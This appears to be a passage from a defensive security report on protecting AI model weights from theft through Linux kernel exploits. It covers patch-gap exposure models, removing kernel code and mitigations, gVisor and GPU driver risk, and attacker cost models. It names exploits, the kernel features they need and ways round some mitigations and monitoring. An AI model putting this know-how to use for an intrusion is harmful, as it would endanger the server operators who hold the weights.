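Such mistakes become more likely when maintainers are short of time. Two years ago the kernel's private security list received two or three reports a week, and by May 2026 it was getting five to ten a day. Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, estimated that a third to a half of the 648 patches he handled for one release were low-priority changes prompted by AI. He described his team as "completely overwhelmed".

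The new reporting rules respond to this load and also affect the patch gap. Developers now publish fixes for AI-found bugs immediately and keep only the exploit details private. Secrecy would achieve little if several people have already found the same bug. It's FOSS's *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* adds that public fixes go through automated tests that private ones skip. But attackers can also read the fixes, and may be able to build an exploit before distributions ship an update.

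Current tools probably have fewer flaws left to find, at least in the most heavily searched parts of the kernel, but there is no sign yet that an attacker would have trouble finding a usable one. Operators should expect more public flaws for the next year or two, because developers can only fix a bug after someone has found it, and each discovery opens a new patch gap. In July, Kroah-Hartman predicted "a very long 18 months at the least".

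### How much of the time is a server exposed?

A simple model shows how the number of flaws and the patch gap combine. Suppose that usable flaws become public at random, λ times a year on average, and that each leaves the server open for g days. The server is exposed on a given day if at least one flaw became public in the previous g days. The expected number in that period is λg/365, and for random arrivals the chance of none is exp(−λg/365). The share of time exposed is therefore

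1 − exp(−λg/365).

With eight usable flaws a year, a server is exposed 26% of the time if each flaw stays open for 14 days, and 6% of the time if the operator cuts that time to 3 days. The table gives results for other values.

| Usable flaws a year | Open for 3 days | Open for 14 days | Open for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 14% | 28% |
| 8 | 6% | 26% | 48% |
| 16 | 12% | 46% | 73% |

These figures are only illustrative. UW–Madison had listed nine flaws by early July, a pace of 17 or 18 a year, which is close to the last row of the table. But some of them do not work on every server, and a stripped-down server would avoid several. The figure of eight a year assumes that about half are usable on a given machine. However, the tracker omits flaws in NVIDIA's driver, which would raise the count.

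In the model, flaws arrive independently and at a steady rate. Real flaws come in clusters, because one discovery leads researchers to look for similar bugs nearby. Clustered flaws overlap in time, so a server is exposed for a smaller share of the year than the formula gives, but attackers have more exploits to choose from while it is exposed.

If the gap varies between flaws, the formula works with the average. A single slow update can therefore undo much of the benefit of fast ones. If an operator closes seven flaws in 3 days each and leaves the eighth open for 60 days, the average is about 10 days and the server is exposed 20% of the time.

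The formula gives the chance that a flaw is open at one random moment, such as when an intruder gets a foothold. An intruder who stays unnoticed on the server has a better chance, because they can wait for the next flaw. If they stay for T days, the chance that at least one flaw is open during that time is 1 − exp(−λ(g + T)/365). With eight flaws a year and a 3-day gap, that is 51% for a 30-day stay and 87% for a 90-day stay, provided the intruder can use each flaw before the operator closes it. Shortening the gap from 14 days to 3 lowers the 90-day figure only from 90% to 87%, so finding the foothold quickly helps more against such an intruder.

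All of this applies to attackers who rely on public flaws. For an attacker with a private exploit, the gap starts when they find the flaw and ends only when someone else finds it and the server receives the fix.

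## Which kernel attacks does hardening stop?

Hardening is meant to reduce the number of kernel flaws an intruder can exploit on a given server. An operator can remove kernel code that an intruder could otherwise reach, so that flaws in it no longer matter. For code that has to stay, the operator can turn on exploit mitigations, which are kernel features that don't fix a flaw but make it harder to use to take control of the machine. Removing code works against every class of flaw, including flaws nobody has found yet, while exploit mitigations work mainly against flaws that corrupt memory.

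### Removing code that an attacker can reach

Linux comes with thousands of modules for particular hardware, file systems and network protocols, and it loads many of them automatically when a program first tries to use a feature they provide. An ordinary user can therefore make the kernel load code that nobody on the server has ever needed. An administrator can prevent this by blocking particular modules, disabling module loading after startup, or compiling a kernel without the unneeded features.

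The Copy Fail vulnerability was in AF_ALG, an interface that lets ordinary programs use the kernel's encryption functions. ebiggers, who works on the kernel's encryption code, considers AF_ALG almost completely unnecessary because programs have their own encryption code, and strongly recommends compiling kernels without it. This is also more reliable than blocking the module, because a few common enterprise distributions build the code into the kernel itself, where blocking the module has no effect.

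An operator who removes code only after a flaw becomes public can stay vulnerable to the next one. Blocking Copy Fail's module did not protect against Dirty Frag, The Hacker News reported about a week later. But the modules operators blocked because of Dirty Frag also contained the next flaw, Fragnesia. According to Tenable's *Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300)*, blocking them protected against both flaws, while the Dirty Frag patches did not fix Fragnesia.

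Blocking these modules disables IPsec, a protocol for encrypting network traffic, and the Andrew File System, a way of sharing files between machines, according to iTNews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. A model server is unlikely to need the file system, but some operators use IPsec between their servers and would have to switch to another form of encryption before blocking the modules.

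User namespaces also give attackers access to more code. A process that is root inside a namespace can reach kernel code that normally only administrators can use, such as the code that changes network settings, and a flaw there may give it control of the host. Without such a flaw, root inside a namespace has no special power over the host. *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents exploit known flaws, relies on this limit by keeping the secret that an agent must steal on a disk device that root inside a namespace cannot open.

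Administrators can stop ordinary programs from creating user namespaces. Mascellino reports that this should block the public exploit for ZDI-CAN-33367, but containers that run without root need user namespaces. Ubuntu restricts them through AppArmor. Wiz's researchers consider this only a partial defence against Fragnesia, since an attacker may find a way around it, according to the security company Hive Pro.

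User namespaces can also protect the host if trusted container software sets them up. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security research, describes a defence of this kind that blocked seven of nine known attacks on container software. An operator can therefore have the container software place each container in a user namespace and still prevent the programs inside from creating more.

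System-call filters can block programs from reaching kernel code without removing that code. For instance, a seccomp filter can stop a program from opening an AF_ALG socket, because the type of socket is a plain number in the call. According to Wiz, Dirty Frag is less likely to work in a container that uses Kubernetes' default seccomp profile, partly because the exploit usually needs a powerful network capability. The survey also reports research in which capabilities, seccomp and mandatory access control prevented privilege escalation better than container isolation did. This is plausible because a container shares the host's kernel.

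### Putting a second kernel in front

gVisor offers another approach for kernel code that is too basic to remove or filter. Its central process, the Sentry, receives a container's system calls and carries them out with its own code, written in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. When the Sentry needs something from the host, it makes its own system call. According to gVisor, the Sentry never passes a container's call straight through to the host, but in practice it does pass GPU commands through.

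A seccomp filter restricts the Sentry to a small set of host calls. In the default configuration, the Sentry cannot create network sockets on the host. An attacker would usually have to take over the Sentry through a flaw in gVisor and then find a host flaw that the permitted calls can reach. For example, the gVisor project says that gVisor blocks CVE-2022-0185, an older kernel flaw, at both stages. The Sentry handles the calls for namespaces and capabilities itself, and the filter stops a compromised Sentry from making the host calls that the exploit needs.

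The same design should help against flaws in epoll and futexes, which practically every server needs. A program inside gVisor uses the Sentry's version of these features and cannot choose the arguments passed to the host's system calls. Some workloads run more slowly as a result, and programs that need unusual kernel features may not work. gVisor relies on the host for protection against attacks on the hardware.

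A virtual machine has its own kernel too, which can keep customers away from the host's kernel, but the host code that runs virtual machines adds attack surface. Cozystack's *CVE-2026-43499 (GhostLock)* (2026), a cloud platform vendor's assessment of its own product, concluded that customers had no workable way to reach the flaw in the host kernel. It also told operators to install an update that fixed both GhostLock and Januscape, a flaw in the kernel code that runs virtual machines.

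### How many of the 2026 flaws could a model server have avoided?

The example in this section is a server that only runs models. It has no virtual machines, shares no files with other machines and does not use IPsec or Multipath TCP. Ordinary programs on it cannot create user namespaces. The table lists 16 flaws or groups of related flaws from 2026, nine of them from UW–Madison's tracker.

| Flaw | Feature the attack needed | Could the server do without it? |
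|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | AF_ALG encryption interface | Yes |
| Dirty Frag and Fragnesia | IPsec modules and user namespaces; for Dirty Frag, alternatively the rxrpc network module | Yes |
| Dirty Decrypt | rxrpc network module | Yes |
| PinTheft | rds network modules | Yes |
| CIFSwitch | Tools for Windows-style file shares | Yes |
| pedit COW | Editing of network packets by the traffic-control code | Yes |
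| CVE-2026-53264 | Traffic-control code and user namespaces | Yes |
| ZDI-CAN-33367 | User namespaces, for the public exploit | Yes |
| CVE-2026-98432 | Multipath TCP, for the known exploit | Yes |
| NFS2ROOT | The kernel's NFS file server | Yes |
| Januscape | Virtual machines | Yes |
| CVE-2026-99312 | Virtual machines on some AMD servers | Yes |
| DirtyClone | Socket buffers, which hold network data | No |
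| Bad Epoll | epoll | No |
| CVE-2026-43074 | epoll | No |
| GhostLock | Futexes | No |

By this count, the stripped-down server would have avoided 12 of the 16, or 75%. Dirty Frag shows why an operator has to remove several features at once. It combines two flaws so that one works where the other does not, and a server is safe from it only if both are blocked. The IPsec flaw needs user namespaces, which Ubuntu restricts. The rxrpc flaw doesn't need them, but it needs a module that Ubuntu loads by default and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1 does not include.

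CVE-2026-53264 was a race condition in the Linux kernel code that schedules network traffic. Without user namespaces, an ordinary program could not have used it to become root. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*, Lee Jia Jie found the bug with the help of AI during an internship at the security company STAR Labs.

The last four rows cover attacks on code that an operator cannot remove. The code affected by GhostLock is in all standard kernel builds, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-010 Locking Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026).

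Some classifications are uncertain. DirtyClone may depend on a network feature that the server could do without. If so, the count would rise to 13. For ZDI-CAN-33367 and the TCP flaw, the table reflects only the known exploits, and attackers may find other routes. If they found them for both, the count would fall to 10. The range is 10 to 13 out of 16, or about 63% to 81%.

The result depends more on which flaws receive attention. In September, Antipov (2026) reported in *Патчи уже есть, эксплойты тоже* that root exploits had been published for 18 Linux flaws that already had patches. On the pessimistic assumption that none of these were in the table and the server could have avoided none of them, the share would drop to 12 of 34, or 35%.

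Chung, who found Bad Epoll, writes in the account Schaumann passed on that only about ten (8%) of the roughly 130 flaws exploited in Google's kernelCTF programme are candidates for taking over an Android phone. Copy Fail, for example, is not a candidate because it needs modules that Android never loads. A server that took the same approach could probably avoid most of the flaws too, though perhaps not as many, because Android restricts ordinary apps more than most servers restrict their programs.

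Hardening that removes 75% of usable flaws still reduces exposure substantially. Under the model in the previous section, a server with 16 usable flaws a year, each open for 14 days, is exposed 46% of the time. With four flaws, the figure falls to 14%. But the operator gets this reduction only by removing the affected code before the flaws become public. The count also leaves out GPU drivers, which a model server needs.

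### Making flaws harder to exploit

Exploit mitigations are for the code that stays. Three of the main ones are address randomisation, allocator hardening and control-flow checks.

Many exploits require the address of something in kernel memory. Address randomisation places the kernel's code at a different address each time the machine boots. But the code moves as one block, so an attacker who learns the address of one known function can calculate the addresses of the others. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), a benchmark whose Linux part uses 20 known flaws, therefore counts finding the start of the kernel's code as a separate task.

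Attackers who can already run programs on a machine can often find out where the kernel is in memory. Some do this by measuring how long the processor takes to access certain addresses. NebuSec, the security company that published the GhostLock exploit, called preventing such leaks "close to a losing battle" in a July 2026 mailing-list message. It still said weak randomisation in the kernel was much of the reason GhostLock could be exploited, because the flaw itself doesn't reveal any addresses to the attacker.

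One Linux option shifts the kernel's stack, the working memory for each system call, by a small random amount. NebuSec estimated that with this option on, the GhostLock exploit would succeed less than 2% of the time, compared with 97% in its finders' tests. An attacker could try again, and 35 independent attempts at 2% each would give about a 51% chance of at least one success. But failed attempts to corrupt memory often crash the machine, and an operator would probably investigate long before 35 attempts.

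Allocator hardening makes it harder for an attacker to control which data end up next to each other, or in memory that the kernel has just released. The kernel keeps pools of memory for small objects. To exploit a use-after-free, an attacker usually has to place chosen data in the memory that the kernel released too early. One Linux option keeps several copies of each general-purpose pool and randomly assigns each part of the kernel to one of them, so the attacker's data are likely to end up in the wrong pool. Chung's Bad Epoll exploit used a technique that can get around this separation by making the kernel take back a whole block of memory from one pool and use it for another.

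Control-flow checks protect the order in which the kernel executes its code. The kernel often calls a function through a pointer in memory, and an attacker who overwrites the pointer can make the kernel run different code. Before such a call, the check compares the function's type with the type the calling code expects and stops the kernel if they do not match. Similar protection exists for the addresses functions return to.

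Control-flow checks may come too late to protect model weights. They make it harder to divert the kernel's execution, which the Bad Epoll exploit does in its final step to become root. But the exploit can already read kernel memory at will before that step, so an attacker who only wanted the weights could stop there and copy them from main memory.

| Flaw class | Removing the code | Address randomisation | Allocator hardening | Control-flow checks |
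|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use-after-free | Stops it | Helps if the exploit needs a kernel address | Makes it harder to refill the released memory | Help if the exploit diverts execution |
| Out-of-bounds write | Stops it | Helps if the exploit needs a kernel address | Makes it harder to place a useful target next to the flaw | Help if the exploit diverts execution |
| Race condition | Stops it | Helps only if the race corrupts memory | Helps only if the race corrupts memory | Help only if the exploit diverts execution |
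| Logic error | Stops it | Usually no help | Usually no help | Usually no help |

### Why Copy Fail got past these defences

An attacker can use Copy Fail to alter a cached file without having to know a kernel address, refill freed memory or divert the kernel's execution. None of the three mitigations blocks such a write. Xint Code explains that the write always works and that the attacker controls its contents.

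Dirty Frag works similarly. Hyunwoo Kim, who discovered it, says it needs no precise timing, has a very high success rate, and does not crash the kernel if it fails. An attacker can therefore retry without the warning signs that a failed memory-corruption attack often produces.

Flaws that let a user change cached files were common in 2026. They account for at least four of the 16 rows in the table above: Copy Fail, the Dirty Frag group, Dirty Decrypt and ZDI-CAN-33367. The stripped-down server would have avoided all four, which suggests that an operator with little time should start by removing code. Exploit mitigations matter more for GhostLock and other memory-corruption flaws in code that can't be removed.

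### What Google's kernelCTF measures

It is hard to tell how much mitigations help. Google acknowledged this in a 2022 statement, reproduced in Slashdot's *Google's New Bug Bounties Include Their Custom Linux Kernel's Experimental Security Mitigations*, and decided to measure their effectiveness by paying people to break them. Until then, every successful attack in its bounty programme for cloud containers had exploited a flaw in the Linux kernel. Google (2023) then launched kernelCTF to focus on the kernel and its mitigations.

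Participants get an ordinary account on a test machine and must use a kernel exploit to steal a secret, called a flag. The rules that Google published when its long-term kernel was version 6.1 describe three targets:

| Target | Configuration | Reward or requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term kernel | A recent kernel without io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data, and later also without the firewall code nftables | $21,337, plus $10,000 for at least 90% reliability, $20,000 for not using user namespaces and $20,000 for a zero-day |
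| Container-Optimized OS | The kernel that Google uses for its cloud container service | $21,000, or half that if the exploit uses user namespaces or io_uring |
| Mitigation kernel | An older kernel with Google's experimental mitigations | The exploit must bypass the mitigations and succeed at least 70% of the time |

The requirement is lower for the mitigation kernel because it assigns memory pools at random, which makes even a good exploit fail some of the time. This kernel also receives updates less often than the others, which gives participants more known flaws to try, so they can test the mitigations without first finding a new one.

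*Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges* (gHale, 2026) reports that Bad Epoll earned its finders $92,337. Under the rules, that equals the base reward and all three bonuses for the long-term kernel ($71,337) plus the full reward for Container-Optimized OS ($21,000). The total implies that the exploit worked without user namespaces, so restricting them would not have stopped it. The exploit succeeded 99% of the time on the long-term kernel and 98% on Container-Optimized OS.

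A larger award, $113,337, reportedly went to an exploit for CVE-2025-39964, another flaw in AF_ALG. Two programs writing to the same encryption socket at once could leave the kernel's records of it inconsistent. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-39964* lists only crashes and corrupted results as possible effects, so an operator relying on it alone might have postponed the update. Red Hat's temporary remedy is to keep the af_alg module from loading. An operator who had removed AF_ALG on ebiggers's advice would have avoided both this flaw and Copy Fail. A model server could easily have avoided this flaw, but not the one that earned the other award, which was similar in size.

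Participants have also beaten the mitigation kernel. *One shot, Triple kill* describes how Kim, Lee and Yun of KAIST, a South Korean university, used a single known flaw, CVE-2023-3390, against all three targets. A small academic team could therefore overcome Google's mitigations in 2023. The mitigations have changed since, so this result is weak evidence about the present version.

kernelCTF is the best public test of kernel hardening because its attacks have to work on a real, up-to-date system and Google checks how reliable they are. However, it records successes and not the attempts that people abandoned. If a mitigation made nine out of ten flaws useless, the tenth would still produce an award and the other nine might never appear in the records. The programme can show that a mitigation is not a complete barrier, but it cannot show what share of attacks the mitigation stops. None of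 the three targets described in the rules tests NVIDIA's driver either.

### The GPU driver remains

A model server cannot remove the GPU driver, so gVisor has to let some commands through to it, using a component called nvproxy. When a program sends a GPU command, nvproxy copies the command's data into the Sentry's memory, adjusts any addresses or file references that would be wrong on the host, and sends the command to NVIDIA's driver. Because nvproxy does not reproduce the driver's own logic, GPU work runs almost as fast as it would without gVisor, but the host's driver still processes data from an untrusted program.

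gVisor says that it is "much less effective" against flaws in NVIDIA's drivers than against other kernel flaws. It can block an attack only if the attack uses a command it does not support. It also does not check the memory areas that a program gives the GPU for direct access.

An operator can still limit which commands nvproxy passes to the driver. By default, it allows only commands for computing and basic GPU management, and the operator has to enable graphics and video separately. A server that runs language models can usually keep these defaults.

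Installing gVisor for security could lengthen the patch gap for the NVIDIA driver. gVisor supports only certain driver versions, in line with those that Google offers in its cloud container service, and it normally requires an exact match. When NVIDIA publishes a security fix, an operator who runs gVisor may therefore have to wait until gVisor supports the fixed driver. The operator can force gVisor to treat the new driver like an older one, but gVisor's developers do not support this.

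The driver could account for much of the remaining risk. Suppose a hardened server has four usable flaws a year in the rest of the kernel, each open for 14 days, and is exposed 14% of the time. If the driver adds two usable flaws a year, each open for 30 days, exposure rises to about 27%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has a reliable count of usable driver flaws. Exploit mitigations may help with some driver flaws, but Quarkslab's exploit overcame address randomisation.

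Android has tried to make part of the GPU driver unreachable. Google and Arm sorted the commands of Arm's Mali driver into three groups: commands that ordinary apps need, commands for measuring performance, and commands that are either for developing the driver or no longer used by current software. An SELinux policy lets ordinary apps use the first group, reserves the second for debugging tools and apps marked for debugging, and blocks the third, with some exceptions for older apps.

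Google introduced the policy in stages to avoid breaking apps. It first applied the restrictions to selected system apps and logged forbidden commands without blocking them. After checking the logs, it extended the restrictions to all apps by default and let developers request exceptions. The announcement includes no measurements of the security benefit, such as how many past Mali exploits the policy would have stopped. Google argues that unreachable flaws are harmless, including undiscovered ones. That is correct for the blocked commands, but an exploit that uses only the commands ordinary apps need would still work.

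The method would be harder to apply to NVIDIA's driver. Arm now publishes a classification of Mali commands, whereas gVisor's developers had to compile their own lists of NVIDIA commands. In addition, SELinux distinguishes ioctl commands only by number, so, like seccomp, it would have to allow all the commands behind RM_CONTROL or none.

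## Does a higher cost of attack keep out the most capable intruders?

A hardened server still has exploitable flaws, particularly in the GPU driver, so an intruder with enough time and money can expect to find one. Hardening makes the attack more expensive and less reliable. Some security experts think this achieves little against a state, which can pay almost any price. Others think that price, unreliability and the risk of discovery determine which attacks happen, so raising them offers protection.

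### Classes of attacker

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) sorts attacks into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up on protecting research ideas, keep the same classes:

| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
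|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for months, or one insider | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
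| OC5 | 1,000 people with knowledge years ahead of anything public, for years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their few top priorities |

The budgets exclude what the attacker already has, which for an OC4 attacker includes a large technical infrastructure and the legal cover of a state.

RAND matches these classes with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop OC3 attacks. For SL5, RAND requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most OC5 attacks. In 2024 it considered SL5 unachievable, and it did not think anyone could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state.

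The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were divided about the top levels. At the extremes, some thought the measures for SL3 would keep out every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### Which attackers does Anthropic plan for?

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, limits which attackers its security policy covers. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections are for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic tested whether such a model was "highly protected against non-state attackers", including criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies and the company's own employees. It included state programmes only if they used broad, untargeted techniques. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the scope further by excluding all sophisticated insiders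 and all insiders compromised by a state, having previously excluded only insiders who were both.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026 commits the company to protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It also recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. Anthropic says it can't commit to following this recommendation alone. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company reasons that it might fall behind if it kept such commitments and its competitors did not, which it believes would be bad for safety.

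Anthropic's firm commitment therefore covers roughly OC3, without the most capable insiders. For the best-resourced attackers, it promises research into new defences.

Companies also have little commercial reason to go further. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that each additional layer of protection costs much more than the last, but much of the benefit goes to society rather than the company that pays. It concludes that SL5 will require government help, such as shared funding or guaranteed purchases.

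### What does a kernel exploit cost?

RAND puts the price of a single zero-day at $10,000 to $2.5 million, depending on the platform. This range is at least two years old and covers all kinds of software, so it is only a rough guide to the current price of a Linux exploit.

More recently, Google paid a bounty of $92,337 for the Bad Epoll exploit. That is a floor on the market price, since a buyer normally has to offer more than the seller could get legally. Some buyers might pay considerably more for this flaw, because it also threatens Android phones and, as gHale reports, an attacker can trigger it from inside the restricted process in which Chrome displays web pages.

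A bounty doesn't show what an exploit costs to make. An attacker who develops one in-house pays mainly for people's time, and in at least one recent case that cost was modest. In STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026), Lee Jia Jie, the intern who found CVE-2026-53264, describes how he exploited it while still new to the Linux kernel. He entered the exploit in TyphoonPwn, a hacking contest with prizes of 70,000, 35,000 and 17,500 (presumably US dollars) for the first three people to take over a Linux desktop. In his own tests on a similar laptop, it worked in all ten attempts, taking 9 to 111 seconds.

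He never got to use it in the contest, because he drew the eighth turn among 11 participants and three others won before him. So at least four people or teams probably had a working exploit for the same system at the same time. Prizes totaling 122,500, or about 11,000 per participant, were enough to attract them. But the participants may also have wanted publicity or experience, so an exploit may cost more than 11,000 to develop.

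Using such an exploit against an AI company would cost more. Lee's exploit needs user namespaces and depends on the exact layout of one kernel build, and he expects adapting it to other builds to be much harder, or sometimes impossible. An attacker would also have to pay for a foothold and for a way to get the weights out.

### Does AI make exploits cheaper?

AI helped Lee find the flaw, write a program that demonstrated it and speed up the attack. The first version took over 15 minutes to hit the right moment, and the final one took about five seconds. He was surprised by how good AI was at finding kernel bugs, but he also noticed poor reasoning and clear blind spots. His own judgment remained crucial, especially for fine-tuning.

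Lee worked mostly alone, like an OC2 attacker, but his employer specialises in such attacks and he had already written an exploit for a known flaw. Nevo, who led RAND's work on model weights, predicts in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly empower attackers who have fewer resources. Lee's experience fits that prediction.

The same tools can make an exploit lose its value sooner, because other people find the flaw too. Someone else reported Lee's flaw two days before the contest. RAND cites research from 2017 in which outsiders took a median of five years to discover a zero-day that an exploit developer had already found. If an exploit costs $200,000 to develop and lasts five years, keeping one ready costs $40,000 a year. If it lasts only six months, the cost rises to $400,000 a year, and AI would have to cut the development cost to $20,000 to bring the annual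 cost back to $40,000.

A higher cost of attack probably hurts the most capable attackers least. Human researchers can still find flaws that AI misses, as they did with Bad Epoll. A team that can find such flaws may keep its exploits for longer, whereas a group that relies on common AI tools will often find the same flaws as everyone else. AI could therefore make attacks cheaper for small groups while leaving states with a lasting advantage.

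### The case that a state can always pay

Even the highest price in RAND's range, $2.5 million, is a quarter of the maximum budget for an OC4 operation and 0.25% of the maximum for an OC5 operation. If hardening raised that price tenfold, to $25 million, an OC5 attacker could still buy the exploit with 2.5% of the maximum budget.

The purchase price also overstates what a state pays for each attack. According to RAND, states build capabilities and reuse them many times, so each additional attack costs them much less than the first. States may also get exploits in ways that no criminal group can. China, for instance, requires researchers to report zero-days to the state before they tell the affected vendor.

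Blocking two zero-days may make an operator safe from an attacker who has only two, but it achieves little against one who has 50. RAND says that an attacker with a large stock of exploits can overcome software-based monitoring and a modest number of defensive layers. It therefore asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

People who design defences against states don't count on a secure kernel. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software alone at the most critical points and wants hardware to enforce the protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft that aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, calls for AI chips that protect the weights even if the host machine is compromised. Such chips would be unnecessary if raising the cost of kernel exploits were enough to keep states out.

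### The case for raising the price

States also have to choose their targets. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. At $10 million each, 100 operations cost $1 billion. If defences raised the cost to $100 million each, the same money would pay for only ten. The most valuable AI company might still be among the ten targets, but 90 others would be spared.

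Unreliability may be harder to overcome than a high price. Suppose an exploit succeeds with probability s on each attempt, and each failed attempt has a chance d of alerting the operator, who then stops the attack. If the intruder keeps trying, the chance of succeeding before the operator notices is

s / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − d)).

NebuSec estimates that the kernel option that randomly shifts the stack would cut the GhostLock exploit's success rate from 97% to less than 2%. If each failure has a 20% chance of raising the alarm, the operator would stop the attack less than 1% of the time without the option and 91% of the time with it, assuming a 2% success rate.

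Spending more doesn't by itself improve a state's odds here, because the kernel chooses the random values on the target machine. But the state can look for another exploit that doesn't depend on them, like Copy Fail. The argument therefore holds best for attackers with few exploits to choose from.

### When does an attack pay?

A simple model brings price, reliability and discovery together. An attack is worthwhile for the attacker if

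pV > C + qL,

where p is the chance of success, V the value of the weights to the attacker, C the cost of the attack, q the chance of discovery and L the loss if discovered. For a criminal, L might include arrest. For a state, it might include sanctions or the exposure of its agents.

The value of stolen weights, V, differs greatly between attackers. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. A state that wants a newer model's capabilities might value the weights at several times those amounts. A criminal group would have to sell the weights or blackmail the owner, and would probably get only a small fraction of that.

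The figures in the table are only illustrative. Both attackers have a 0.3 chance of success and a 0.4 chance of discovery, and the attack initially costs each of them $200,000.

| | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the weights (V) | $2 million | $500 million |
| Loss if discovered (L) | $500,000 | $50 million |
| Expected gain (pV) | $600,000 | $150 million |
| Expected loss from discovery (qL) | $200,000 | $20 million |
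| Net gain if the attack costs $200,000 | $200,000 | $129.8 million |
| Net gain if the attack costs $2 million | −$1.6 million | $128 million |

The tenfold increase in cost deters the criminal group but reduces the state's net gain by less than 2%. The group would give up once the attack cost more than $400,000, twice the original cost. The state would continue until the cost reached $130 million, or 650 times the original.

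Discovery alone doesn't deter the state in this example either. Even if discovery were certain, the state would expect to gain $150 million and lose $50 million. The operator would do better to reduce the attack's chance of success. If the attack succeeded only 9% of the time and the operator discovered it the other 91%, the state's expected gain would be about $46 million and its expected loss from discovery about $45 million, so it would roughly break even before paying for the attack. Making an attack less reliable can therefore deter a state that would pay a higher price for it, as long as the state has no better exploit.

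### What the model leaves out

An attacker can use an exploit more than once. If a state spends $2 million on an exploit for a hardened kernel and uses it against 20 targets, each attack costs $100,000, half the cost of using the $200,000 exploit once.

Each use may also reveal the exploit. If the exploit is worth $5 million to the state in other operations, a 0.4 chance of discovery adds $2 million to the expected cost of using it. That hardly matters if the state expects to gain $150 million. But if the weights are worth only $5 million to the state, its expected gain would be $1.5 million, less than the added cost. The risk of exposure therefore deters theft of less valuable models more than theft of the leading ones. Discovering the exploit after the theft also doesn't recover the weights.

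The attacker may also have a cheaper way in. In the example, suppose the criminal group could bribe an employee for $300,000, with the same chances of success and discovery. The total expected cost would be $500,000, and the theft would be profitable again despite the hardened kernel. Once a kernel exploit costs more than a bribe, raising the exploit's cost further gives the operator little extra protection.

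The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human routes, such as bribery and careless conversation, as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. This is weaker evidence for weights than for research ideas, because an employee can explain an idea from memory but has to copy the weights. But copying them may not require attacking a server. The speaker in *Security*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, although companies would probably end this practice.

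### What evidence would settle the question?

Both sides can accept that a state could break into a hardened server if it tried hard enough, but they disagree about how often hardening would make it fail, get caught or choose another target. An operator could test part of this by hiring several attack teams with budgets of, say, $100,000, $1 million and $10 million. Each team would attack two copies of the same server, only one of them hardened, and the operator would record whether it got in, how long it worked and what alarms it set off. If the $10 million teams succeeded equally often on both servers and set off no more alarms on the hardened one, hardening would only have made the attack more expensive. If they failed or got caught much more often on the hardened server, hardening would offer real protection even against large budgets.

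Such a test can't reproduce a state's stock of exploits or its choice of targets. Investigations of real thefts could provide evidence about the choice of targets. If states kept bribing employees or stealing passwords even though they had suitable kernel exploits, the price of an exploit would not be what stopped them from attacking the kernel. A current series of exploit prices would also be useful, especially if it distinguished between ordinary and hardened kernels.

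The lack of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that hardening works. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The limited evidence about states' capabilities suggests that hardening does not keep them out. Documents leaked from the CIA in 2017 described exploits for iPhones, Android, Windows, macOS, Linux and the major web browsers.

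On present evidence, hardening should deter many criminal groups and make some state operations not worth the effort. Operators would be unwise to rely on it to protect a model that a leading state has made a top-priority target.

### Can an operator detect a theft after a kernel compromise?

The risk of discovery deters attackers only if the operator has a realistic chance of noticing them. Monitoring software on a server gets most of its information from the kernel, including which programs are running, which files they open and where they send data. An attacker who controls the kernel can hide these activities or falsify the records, so a log with no suspicious entries is then no evidence that the server is uncompromised.

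The attacker can't change records that have already left the machine. If the server immediately sends its logs to a separate, well-protected computer, the operator keeps everything logged up to the compromise, including failed attempts, crashes and strange behaviour by the GPU driver. Equipment outside the server, such as a network switch, can also keep recording what the server sends after the compromise. At SL4, RAND recommends that hardware protect the monitoring logs and that an automated system search them for anomalies.

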